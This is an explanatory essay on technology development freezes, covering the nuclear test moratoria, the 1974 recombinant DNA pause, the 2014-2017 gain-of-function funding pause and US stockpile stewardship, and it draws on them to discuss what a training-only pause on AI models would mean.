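# Precedents for freezing technology development while existing systems stay in use

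## Three development freezes and what stayed in use

A development freeze is a halt on making or testing new versions of a technology that leaves the existing versions in use. The United States has kept one on nuclear weapons since 1992, setting off no nuclear test explosions while keeping thousands of warheads in service. Biologists adopted a much shorter one in 1974, when they put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Between 2014 and 2017 the US government withheld new funding from experiments that could make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous, while routine tracking of influenza continued. Most such halts are moratoria, meaning the people who declare them call them temporary, whether they act by agreement, law or voluntary restraint. Some have lasted much longer than their sponsors expected.

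Every development freeze has the same working parts:

- the existing stock, which is whatever warheads, products, organisms or AI models people had already made when the freeze began
- the banned activity
- the upkeep that the stock needs if it is to go on working safely
- the line between upkeep and the banned activity, which can be hard to draw because both may need the same people, equipment and materials
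- the party that enforces the halt, along with its means of verification (ways of checking that others are keeping to it)
- the way out, meaning the date, event or decision that ends the halt

A freeze can be strict in one of these parts and loose in another. For example, the nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium had a clear ban but nobody to police it.

### The three cases

Governments have twice stopped nuclear testing for years at a stretch. According to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a joint moratorium in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. It lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The current halt dates from 1992, when President George H. W. Bush signed a law suspending American underground tests. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests by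 then, according to the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Later presidents have kept to the halt, and the stockpile stewardship programme maintains the warheads without test explosions.

On 26 July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues published a letter asking researchers to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. One type put resistance genes into bacterial species that lacked that resistance. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosomes and can pass to one another. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the letter appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. The pause lasted until a conference in California in February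 1975.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. On 17 October 2014, after a run of safety lapses in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work that could make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), from the Department of Health and Human Services, sets out the terms. Officials planned to end the pause within a year, but it lasted more than three. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, lifted it on 19 December 2017 in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

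| Case | Dates | What stopped | What stayed in use | Who imposed it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint nuclear test moratorium | 31 October 1958 to 1 September 1961 | Nuclear weapon tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | All three arsenals | The three governments, each on itself | The Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed |
| US nuclear test moratorium | 1992 to the present | American underground test explosions | 13,708 US warheads at the end of fiscal 1992; 3,748 in September 2023 | Congress, by law; later presidents, by policy | Still in place in autumn 2026, though President Trump has ordered a return to testing |
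| Recombinant DNA pause | 26 July 1974 to February 1975 | Two types of gene-joining experiment | Other laboratory work; almost no products existed | Scientists, on themselves | The Asilomar conference replaced it with containment rules |
| Gain-of-function funding pause | 17 October 2014 to 19 December 2017 | New federal money for experiments likely to enhance influenza, MERS or SARS viruses | Influenza surveillance, study of natural strains, vaccine making | The US government, as funder | HHS issued a review process for such research |

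The recombinant DNA pause began in July 1974 with Berg's letter, which also asked for a meeting on the hazards. The scientists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 were deciding how to end the pause. Popular accounts often misdate it to 1975 and call it the Asilomar moratorium. This may be partly because there had already been an Asilomar conference in 1973, which *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* lists among the discussions that led up to the letter. Participants at the 1975 meeting agreed that containment should match the estimated risk of an experiment as closely as possible. They settled on four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent*, an article on the rhetoric of gene editing, treats as the meeting's most significant result.

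Berg's group asked for a halt to only the two types of experiment above. They asked that a third type, linking animal DNA to plasmids, not be undertaken "lightly", and most of the young field could carry on. Even careful summaries sometimes also get the scope wrong, describing a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in general.

### How much was in use

The three cases differ most in the size of what they left alone.

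The Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 13,708 warheads at the end of fiscal 1992 and 3,748 in September 2023, a fall of 73 per cent. The test moratorium does not explain this fall, because a ban on test explosions does not require anyone to dismantle warheads, and the stock had already dropped by more than a third in the three years before the halt, from 22,217 in 1989, as the Cold War ended. Not every warhead counted is in use in the strict sense, since the figures include inactive warheads, which the military keeps in depots with their tritium bottles removed. The figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The United States has relied on several thousand weapons for more than three decades without exploding one to check that it works. Upkeep was a serious problem in this case but not in the other two.

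By contrast, when the recombinant DNA pause began in July 1974, the technology was only a few years old. It existed as laboratory strains and plasmids, and almost no customer, patient or farmer depended on it. The pause delayed researchers by some months and put no service at risk. It is therefore a weak precedent for keeping a frozen technology running, but a more useful one for ending a pause.

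Gain-of-function research fits the definition least well. Related, ordinary public-health work stayed in use, namely the surveillance of circulating influenza and the making of vaccines against it, rather than a stock of enhanced viruses that people needed. In answers that HHS published in November 2014, officials said that federally supported surveillance projects should continue unless they involved altering natural samples in ways that made the viruses more transmissible or more harmful, so the pause could still cover some surveillance work. Vaccines also had an unusual upkeep problem, because influenza keeps evolving and an unchanged vaccine can become outdated.

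### Lines, enforcers and exits

The American test moratorium covers any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Experiments that stop short of one are still allowed, and the laboratories had run 34 of them between 1992 and May 2024, according to the Energy Department's count in the Congressional Research Service briefing. Berg's group listed the experiments its request covered, so a biologist could check a plan against the list. The criterion federal officials chose in 2014 was harder to apply because it required a prediction. They asked whether a project could be "reasonably anticipated" to yield a more dangerous virus. NIH at first identified 18 projects that might qualify and wrote to the scientists in charge, asking them to assess their own work. HHS warned that the number could change as the discussions went on. The pause clearly excluded computer modelling and work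 on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

Enforcement of all three freezes was weaker than the word "moratorium" suggests. A testing history in the online archive of ICAAD, an advocacy organisation, calls the 1958 halt "unpoliced". Each government relied on the others' restraint and on what its own intelligence services could find out, and there was steady pressure inside the American government to leave. The Office of the Historian records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued early in the Kennedy administration that the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security. The biologists had no sanction beyond the opinion of their peers. In 2014 the government could use its funding to enforce the pause, but only on researchers who took its money. It stopped work under existing contracts that met the definition, asked scientists with existing grants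 to pause voluntarily, and could only encourage researchers with other funding to join in. The legal scholar Hank Greely, writing in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* while the funding pause was in force, called it a "kind of" Asilomar, but noted that the scientists of 1974 had restrained themselves, whereas this decision came from the top down.

Berg's group tied the end of their pause to a meeting, which took place about seven months later. Officials in 2014 tied the end of theirs to the adoption of a new policy, and the pause lasted over three times as long as planned. Both pauses ended in the way their sponsors had said they would.

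The House sponsors of the 1992 law proposed a one-year moratorium on nuclear testing. The Senate version, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), cut that to nine months but added an end to all testing after 1996 and a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The law also provided that the prohibition on American testing would lift if any other country tested after 30 September 1996. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since, so on the law's own terms the prohibition is gone, and the halt, now in its 34th year, depends on the president's policy. It may not last much longer. President Trump ordered a resumption in October 2025, though in March 2026 a senior State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration,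 which looks after the warheads, set off an underground explosion in Nevada, but NNSA (2026) described it as a chemical one, meant to improve the detection of other countries' nuclear tests.

### The same question for AI

People have also called for halts in AI research. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) likens those calls to earlier ones to suspend genetic engineering experiments. Knowing which computations produce a model and which only run it helps clarify what a development freeze on AI could mean.

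A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters, which are computed through training. In pretraining, the large first stage, a developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the error. In post-training, the developer adjusts the parameters further, using worked examples and scores for good and bad outputs, so that the model follows instructions, writes code that runs, or declines a dangerous request. Inference is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. It ordinarily doesn't change the parameters, so a company can keep serving the same model without any training for as long as it has the chips and electricity.

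A training-only pause would use that separation. It would ban further training that makes a model more capable and leave in service the models already trained when the pause began. Chat assistants and other software that relies on those models would keep working. Post-training would be hard to classify, because a developer may need it to repair a fault in a deployed model but can also use it to make that model better at difficult tasks. The pause would also be hard to enforce, since many of the chips that train models can also run them for users.

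People and firms already depend on deployed AI models, so a halt that switched those models off would impose an immediate loss on all of them. A pause on training alone would only deny them models they do not have yet, so it should be easier to accept, though the historical evidence for this is weak. James Exon of Nebraska, a Democrat with hawkish views on defence, helped pass the 1992 nuclear test moratorium, and the bill he backed left every American warhead in place. That may be why he found it tolerable, but this is a guess. If the models already in service are dangerous, a training-only pause leaves that danger in place, just as a test ban leaves the warheads.

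*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear record for lessons about AI. It describes a common objection to the comparison, which is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Hatz responds that a difference can be informative, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. In a development freeze, AI's wide use makes it attractive to exempt existing models, but it also means that far more people would have a stake in how those models are maintained.

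Vermeer adds that governments find it much harder to control assets that have no physical form, and that effective regimes have mostly concentrated on physical ones. A government can count its warheads, and the United States publishes its total. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy at almost no cost and run in as many copies as the available chips allow. Use of a frozen model could therefore grow many times over during a pause that stopped every training run.

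## How the United States keeps warheads in service without test explosions

As a nuclear warhead sits in storage, some of its gas decays, its explosives harden, and its wiring and seals age. The stockpile stewardship programme exists to find and correct these changes without setting off a nuclear explosion.

### What ages inside a warhead

American warheads work in two stages. In the primary stage, conventional explosives compress the pit, a sphere or shell of plutonium, until a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. The energy from the primary then sets off fusion in the secondary stage, which in large bombs supplies most of the explosive power. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* that the secondary fails completely if the primary produces too little energy. A modest loss of performance in the primary can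 therefore deprive a warhead of most of its power, which is why worries about ageing focus on the primary.

Tritium is the part of a warhead that runs down fastest. The warhead stores this radioactive form of hydrogen in a small bottle and injects it into the plutonium pit during detonation. There the tritium fuses and releases neutrons that cause more of the plutonium to fission. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 57 per cent remains after ten years and 32 per cent after twenty. A warhead last refilled in 1992 would hold only about 15 per cent of its tritium today.

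Crews can make up for tritium decay without a nuclear explosion, because physicists know the decay rate precisely, technicians can measure the gas in a bottle, and a full bottle restores what the warhead has lost. Crews therefore swap the bottles on a schedule. Workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina recycle the old gas, refill the bottles and extract new tritium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025). Decay removes about 5.5 per cent a year, so the government has to make roughly 55 grams annually for every kilogram it wants to keep. In his *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026), the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) put production at 3,300 grams in 2025, up from 223 grams in 2007. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, makes the tritium in a commercial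 reactor.

The other parts age less predictably.

| Part | What changes with age | How engineers check it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium bottle | Loses about 5.5 per cent of its gas a year | Measure the gas | Swap the bottle on a schedule |
| Conventional high explosive | Binder can harden or crack, and the chemistry drifts | Analyse samples and detonate them | Make and fit new explosive |
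| Electronics, batteries, seals | Corrosion, weakening and parts nobody makes any more | Bench tests, and flights of dummy warheads | Fit new components |
| Plutonium pit | Radioactive decay slowly alters the metal | Measure old and new plutonium, run subcritical experiments, simulate | Reuse a stored pit or make a new one |

Williams told Congress that non-nuclear components make up the overwhelming majority of a weapon. A test ban does not restrict work on these parts, so engineers can fire, heat, shake and fly them as often as they like.

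The effects of ageing are harder to judge in the pit, the warhead's plutonium core. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a 40-year-old pit has lost only about a tenth of one per cent of it, but each decay damages the surrounding metal. The decaying nucleus emits a fast helium nucleus and recoils, knocking other atoms out of place, and the helium stays in the metal. Annealing, in which displaced atoms settle back into position, partly repairs the damage, according to *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, a group of independent scientists that has long advised the US government. The remaining damage could change how the metal behaves when the explosives compress it, and nobody can observe that in a whole pit at full scale without a nuclear test.

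### The stewardship cycle

First, the military returns a sample of its deployed warheads to the Pantex Plant in Texas, where technicians take them apart to look for defects. Staff there and at other sites test the components. Engineers also build test assemblies that fly like the real weapon but cannot produce a nuclear reaction. If a fault turns up, the laboratories have to work out whether it is a one-off or affects every warhead of that type.

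Next come experiments on the parts that nobody can test whole. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describe three main kinds in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026):

- In a hydrodynamic experiment, explosives compress a substitute for plutonium that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Under enough shock the metal flows like a liquid, and scientists record how.
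- In a subcritical experiment, explosives compress real plutonium, but in a way that falls short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.
- In a high energy density experiment, lasers or powerful electrical pulses bring small samples to the extreme temperatures and pressures found inside a detonating weapon.

Laboratory experiments do not reproduce a whole explosion, so scientists use computer simulation to combine their results. They write equations for each stage of a detonation, add the material properties measured in experiments, and run the program on a weapon that the United States tested. They correct the program until it reproduces the instrument readings from that test, and can then run it on a warhead with older plutonium or a new component. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts of American weapons, keeps these test records. Its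 *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes them as the basis of staff's certainty today. The method is most reliable for warheads close to the tested designs, and becomes less reliable the more a warhead differs from them.

When sampling or simulation shows that a warhead type is wearing out, NNSA refurbishes it. A life extension programme replaces ageing components so that the type can serve for decades longer. NNSA calls a smaller job an alteration if it leaves the weapon's military capabilities unchanged and a modification if it changes them. Williams reported that NNSA finished the last unit of an alteration to the W88, a submarine-launched warhead, in December 2025 and expects to complete the first W80-4, a refurbished cruise-missile warhead, in 2027.

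Each year, the heads of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the commander of Strategic Command, who would use the weapons, must sign assessments of the warhead types they are responsible for. The law, printed in the U.S. Code's *Stockpile management program*, requires each laboratory head to set up a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories to challenge the assessment. By 1 December, the officials must report whether any underground test is necessary and, if so, which one and why nothing else would settle the problem. They must also list tests that would be useful but not necessary, and say how ready the country is to conduct them.

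The secretaries of defence and energy then send the reports unchanged to the President by 1 February, with any comments they wish to attach. The President sends them to Congress by 15 March. A full round has taken about 14 months, so each round begins before the previous one has finished.

A laboratory director who thinks a test is necessary must say so in writing, and nobody may edit the statement before it reaches the President. The directors certified the stockpile as safe, secure and effective in at least the first 23 rounds of assessment. The reports are classified, however, so outsiders cannot see how close the decision was in any given year. The directors' laboratories also have a financial interest in the result. A laboratory whose budget depends on stewardship has reason to defend the method, although a finding that warheads are ageing could also bring it money.

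### Margin over uncertainty

A successful test explosion used to show directly that a design worked. The laboratories now judge whether a weapon will work by comparing the gap between its expected performance and the minimum it needs with the possible error in their estimates.

Engineers divide a detonation into steps. For each step, they estimate the expected result and the minimum needed for the next step to happen. The margin, M, is the expected result less the minimum. The uncertainty, U, is the combined possible error in the two estimates. If M is comfortably larger than U, the step should work even if the estimates are off, but as M/U falls towards 1, a plausible error could mean failure.

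Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secondary needs at least 6 units of energy from the primary and that simulations predict 10. The margin is 4. If the uncertainty is 2, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Now suppose that ageing lowers the prediction to 9 and that, because nobody has studied plutonium that old, the uncertainty rises to 2.5. The margin is 3 and the ratio drops to 1.2. The warhead would probably still work, but the laboratory would want to raise the ratio. It could do so without a nuclear test, either by increasing the margin, perhaps by changing the tritium bottle more often, or by reducing the uncertainty with experiments on old plutonium.

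JASON defines the end of a pit's life as the point when ageing plutonium causes an "unacceptable loss of Margin" in a particular weapon, so the same plutonium can have different lifetimes in different warheads.

Scientists can track a margin year by year, whereas a test explosion shows only that one specimen worked on one day and reveals little about how the rest of the stock will behave in twenty years. The method's weakness is that U covers only the errors somebody has thought of. If scientists have missed a way for a warhead to fail, the ratio will still look healthy. JASON also warned that statistical studies of old test records are "difficult, and risky" where the original tests were not designed to isolate the effect in question, and asked for outside review of them. The warning is serious because the old tests are the only full-scale evidence available.

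### Law, money and old buildings

Congress wrote the stewardship programme into law in November 1993, a little over a year after the last American test. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters*, gives it two purposes: to ensure that the stockpile is safe, secure and reliable without underground testing, and to preserve the country's skills in nuclear weapons, including design. The second purpose means that the people who look after frozen warheads must stay able to design new ones. On 11 August 1995, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a comprehensive test ban treaty. One of his conditions was a stewardship programme that would keep confidence in the weapons high, according to *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, a Los Alamos technical report.

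Until December 2024, federal law described the management of the stockpile as including "the extension of the effective life of such weapons" and required changes to stay consistent with the basic design parameters. Congress then removed both phrases and told NNSA to carry out "modernization, and replacement, as required". Any change must still be well understood, and the laboratories must be able to certify it without a return to testing. But a refurbished warhead no longer has to be essentially the same weapon, which leaves far more room to build something different while the test moratorium holds.

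Weapons Activities, the account that pays for stewardship, got $19.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and $20.4 billion in fiscal 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate tax and spending act, according to the Department of Energy. The administration has asked for $27.4 billion for fiscal 2027 but may not get that much. A House committee's bill would give NNSA as a whole $27.07 billion, $5.73 billion less than the administration requested for the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The fiscal 2027 request contains no line for nuclear testing, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

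The $27.4 billion request comes to about $7 million a year for each of the 3,748 warheads in the last published count. That overstates the cost of upkeep, because the same account pays for new factories and for seven warhead modernisation programmes running at once. Production facilities take $8.8 billion. Stockpile management, which covers routine maintenance as well as refurbishment and new warheads, takes $6.5 billion. The science that replaces testing, including the supercomputers, takes $4.6 billion, or more than $1 million a year per warhead.

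The laboratories' main experimental facilities were 20 years old on average in 2022. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which uses lasers to produce fusion, is nearing 20, and Sandia's Z machine, which does similar work with electrical pulses, is nearing 30. GAO reported that both need new investment to keep running with less risk of "catastrophic failure". NNSA drew up a plan in 2024 for 46 investments in such facilities over 20 years. It rated 33 of them highly important and wanted work on ten to begin within five years.

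NNSA never finished the part of the plan that covers staff, and more than three decades into the moratorium it has no dependable estimate of what it will cost to keep the people it needs. The laboratories and plants estimated that they needed an extra $1.2 billion a year for their scientific workforce, far more than the agency had expected, and officials set the figures aside as unreliable. In August 2026 NNSA promised GAO a full analysis by the end of 2027.

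### How long plutonium pits last

The best-studied and most expensive question about ageing warheads is how long their plutonium pits last. The United States made pits in quantity at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, which closed in 1989. Los Alamos made 31 more for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that most pits now in the stockpile are at least 30 years old. *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026), by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, estimates their average age at about 43. The country has decades to decide what to do if pits last a century, but it is already late if they last 60 years.

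In 2006 NNSA gave Los Alamos and Livermore until 30 September to estimate lifetimes for the main pit types. The laboratories combined measurements of old plutonium with simulations and the records of past tests. They also made artificially aged samples by adding plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239, so that the metal accumulated decades' worth of damage in a few years. A drawback of this method is that the faster damage leaves the metal less time to anneal. The laboratories concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years.

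JASON reviewed the work and was more optimistic. It found that "most primary types have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years" (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the remaining types had fairly easy fixes. JASON also asked for more research on what might happen over a century and beyond.

Before 2010, scientists had seen no relevant deterioration in plutonium of the stockpile's age. After that, some effects began to appear in both naturally old metal and artificially aged samples. In a two-page letter report in 2019, JASON called for the country to restart pit production quickly while it studied ageing. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, JASON also said it had not had time for a full study. NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021, and Congress asked JASON for a proper review.

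JASON finished that review on 25 March 2026. In July, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reported that NNSA had released the unclassified summary with every word blacked out. NNSA published the summary's text on 7 August but has withheld the full report.

In its first five years, the plan produced direct comparisons of new and old plutonium, better tools for examining the metal, and simulations adjusted to the new results. From these, JASON concluded that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". Its properties change with age, but not by enough to cast doubt on how the weapons would perform now.

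The finding is strong for the present but provides much less information about the future. The public summary gives no new lifetime in years, so it neither confirms nor revises the 2006 estimate of a century. New effects appeared after 2010, so Nuclear Watch New Mexico goes too far in reading the summary as proof that little or nothing has changed since 2006. JASON expects updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon by fiscal 2030.

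The most relevant experiments are also running late. JASON wants NNSA to finish Scorpius sooner. This machine in Nevada will take X-ray images of plutonium during subcritical experiments. In 2023 NNSA expected it to cost $1.8 billion and be ready in 2030. By 2025 the estimate was over $2.2 billion and the date was 2033, according to GAO, so the 2030 assessment will probably have no data from Scorpius.

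### The dispute over new pits

Congress has required NNSA to build the capacity to make 80 pits a year. The agency plans to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River, and wants to raise the Los Alamos figure above 60. Its working estimate for the new plant is $25 billion, which it calls a "budgetary placeholder". It expects to complete the plant between late 2031 and mid-2035. The fiscal 2027 request for pit production is $4.9 billion.

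NNSA has cited ageing as one reason to expand production of plutonium pits. In a draft environmental statement of January 2026, quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the agency argued that it needs more capacity both to satisfy Congress and "to mitigate risks associated with plutonium aging". It rejected relying only on the more than 15,000 existing pits because those are ageing too. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in 2021 that nobody could prove whether 40-year-old pits would work or fail, and that making new ones would remove the uncertainty.

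Critics answer that ageing is a pretext. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) quotes the physicist Dylan Spaulding, who argues that NNSA has other options and that the new pits are meant for new warheads. Nuclear Watch New Mexico argues that because NNSA cannot test new warhead designs while the moratorium lasts, replacing proven weapons with them could reduce confidence in the stockpile or create pressure to test again.

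NNSA's record partly supports the critics. In 2024 it qualified the first pit made for the W87-1, a new modification of an existing warhead. Hagel (2014), then defence secretary, defended the Pentagon's requirement of 50 to 80 pits a year by citing modernisation, up-to-date facilities, and insurance against technical failure or political change. In April 2026, a month after JASON had finished, Williams justified pit production to Congress by citing military requirements and the dangers of depending on one site. He did not mention ageing in that part of his testimony.

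The argument for producing new pits as insurance is stronger than its critics allow. Replacing 3,748 pits at 80 a year would take about 47 years. If full production began in 2035, the job would end around 2082, when a pit of today's average age would be 99 years old. This rough calculation assumes that every pit needs replacing and the stockpile stays the same size, but it still shows that a country that waited until its pits began to fail could not replace them in time. JASON similarly recommended production capabilities "that may be needed to provide options" if ageing causes problems later.

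The evidence supports keeping the ability to make pits, but it does not show that the existing warheads need new pits now. The case for making 80 a year in the early 2030s must therefore depend mainly on the new warheads. The evidence also does not settle how large the plant should be or how fast NNSA should build it.

### What the programme depended on

The United States had an unusually large store of evidence when it stopped testing. Its last test, Divider, took place on 23 September 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory counts it as the nation's 1,030th, while the official total of 1,054 includes 24 joint tests with Britain. Simulation could replace testing because there were so many results to check it against, and a country that stopped after a handful of explosions would have had far fewer. According to Los Alamos, the first annual assessments were short letters that also relied heavily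 on scientists' recent experience of testing. A scientist who was 30 at the time of Divider is now 64, and the programme has had to train successors who have never seen a test.

The warheads that stayed in service were also mature, the product of 47 years of design and testing, and NNSA mostly had to keep them as they were. Small changes to a known design are easier to certify than a new design, which is partly why the current shift to replacement warheads matters.

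The United States government is rich and does not need to profit from its warheads. Congress has paid for the laboratories through seven presidencies, and about 59,000 contractor employees now work at the eight sites. Few private owners would spend that much on a product they hope never to use. Even so, the government let its plants run down. Williams blamed decades of underinvestment after the Cold War for lost production capabilities, and workers at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee still process uranium in a building from the Manhattan Project.

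Warheads spend almost all their time in storage or on alert, so they do not wear out through use. No customer demands new functions from them, and their worst forms of ageing are either slow or easy to predict. But ordinary use never exposes a fault, so a defect can stay in the stockpile for years unless somebody takes a warhead apart to inspect it.

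## What counted as a nuclear test, and how the moratoria held or broke

American laboratories may still detonate explosives around plutonium in Nevada because the government does not count these experiments as nuclear tests. Officials first had to decide whether they counted in secret in 1959, when the country had suspended testing and weapons scientists found a possible fault in warheads already in service.

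### The halt of 1958 to 1961

Alarm about fallout was the main cause of the 1958 moratorium. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll yielded about 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers expected, and dropped radioactive debris on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests spread as traces of fallout turned up in milk. In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of up to 180 monitoring posts could verify a ban on all but small underground explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would open.

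The governments hurried to finish their tests before the suspension, and the United States set off 77 in 1958 alone. Thorn and Westervelt (1987) report in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, a history written for Los Alamos, that the Soviet Union exploded two more weapons in November, after the American suspension had begun, and then stopped.

The testing moratorium rested on unsigned pledges. Eisenhower extended his one-year offer to the end of 1959, and on 29 December he announced that the United States considered itself free to test, though it would give notice first. Moscow had promised to hold off only as long as the Western powers did. France had never joined, and in February 1960 it exploded its first bomb, which let Soviet officials argue that the Western side was still gaining. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the dispute wrecked a Paris summit that might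 have advanced a test-ban treaty. The Geneva talks continued, but the two sides could not agree how many inspections a year each would allow on its territory.

In July 1961, as a crisis built over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded the first device on 1 September, while its diplomats were still negotiating a ban. By the end of the year, 59 Soviet explosions had followed, including a bomb of about 50 megatons on 30 October, still the largest ever detonated. The Soviet Union conducted another 79 in 1962. It exploded more devices in those sixteen months than in the nine years before the moratorium, when it conducted a little over 80 tests.

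President Kennedy resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961, and the United States conducted 96 tests in 1962. The moratorium had therefore delayed testing without reducing it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and they continued testing underground for nearly three decades.

### The experiments Eisenhower allowed

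The warhead problem of 1959 was the risk that an accident would set off a nuclear explosion. In early atomic bombs, engineers kept the plutonium or uranium apart from the conventional explosives until the weapon was armed, so a fire or crash could not cause one. From 1955 designers turned to boosted primaries, which use tritium to get more energy from less material, and in these the plutonium and explosives often had to stay permanently assembled. Such a warhead needed to be "one-point safe", meaning that it would release no appreciable nuclear energy if an accident set off the explosive at any single point. Computers of the time could not predict this reliably, so designers checked it with nuclear tests. More than a third of the 29 tests Los Alamos ran on boosted designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests.

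The last American test series before the moratorium dealt almost entirely with this safety problem, with mixed results. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported that safety seemed to depend heavily on where the detonation began, which cast doubt even on warheads that had passed safety tests. Four weapon systems had entered service in 1958 with primaries that might not be safe. The military halted some production and severely restricted how crews handled the weapons.

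Los Alamos could fit the warheads with mechanical safeguards, which were impractical in several cases, or redesign them, which seemed to require the tests Eisenhower had suspended. In August 1959 the laboratory proposed a third option, now called a hydronuclear experiment. Its staff would build an assembly like the warhead's, but with too little fissile material for a chain reaction to start, and detonate the explosive. They would repeat the experiment with slightly more material each time, stop before the nuclear energy released reached an agreed limit, and use the trend to estimate how the full warhead would behave.

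Eisenhower approved the experiments. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission promised him that no shot would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. On 29 December, Eisenhower publicly mentioned continuing "laboratory-type experiments", a phrase broad enough to cover the work without disclosing it. In a message dated 31 December, the laboratory's director was told that this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

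Crews buried the shots 50 to 100 feet deep and fired the first on 12 January 1960. Los Alamos conducted 35, and the Livermore laboratory ran a smaller number in Nevada. The largest energy release in the early series was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of explosive. The largest overall, in June 1961, was equivalent to four-tenths of a pound, roughly one eighty-millionth of the energy of the Hiroshima bomb.

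The experiments could show whether a warhead was safe but not whether a safer version would still work, because boosting begins only after a primary has released considerable energy. Los Alamos had by chance tested a safer version of one weapon at full power before the halt, so the military could fit it to warheads already in service. When an American bomber crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966, the explosive in one of its bombs went off, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification. Another weapon had no tested alternative, so its designers worked out a safe configuration but had to wait until the moratorium ended to prove it, which took a long series of tests.

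Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country which depends on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" during a test ban. They were weapons scientists defending their field, but the events of 1958 support them. The United States stopped testing when new designs had barely entered service and their safety trials were unfinished. Less than a year into the halt, many of Los Alamos's testing experts had moved to other work, and the laboratory had to assemble a new team. By 1992 the warheads were far better understood, which is largely why the same difficulty has not returned.

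The public learned of the experiments only in 1976, from the memoirs of Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky. The ruling was defensible as physics, because the chemical explosive released far more energy than the nuclear material did. But the party that stood to gain made the ruling alone and did not tell the others, who had no means of finding out.

### The halt since 1992

The Soviet Union stopped testing before the United States did. Its last test, on 24 October 1990, set off eight charges together in the Arctic with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026). In August 1991, after years of protest in Kazakhstan, the authorities closed the Semipalatinsk test site, where the Soviet Union had conducted 456 tests. Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium that October, and American supporters of a halt could then argue that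 the United States no longer had a rival to test against.

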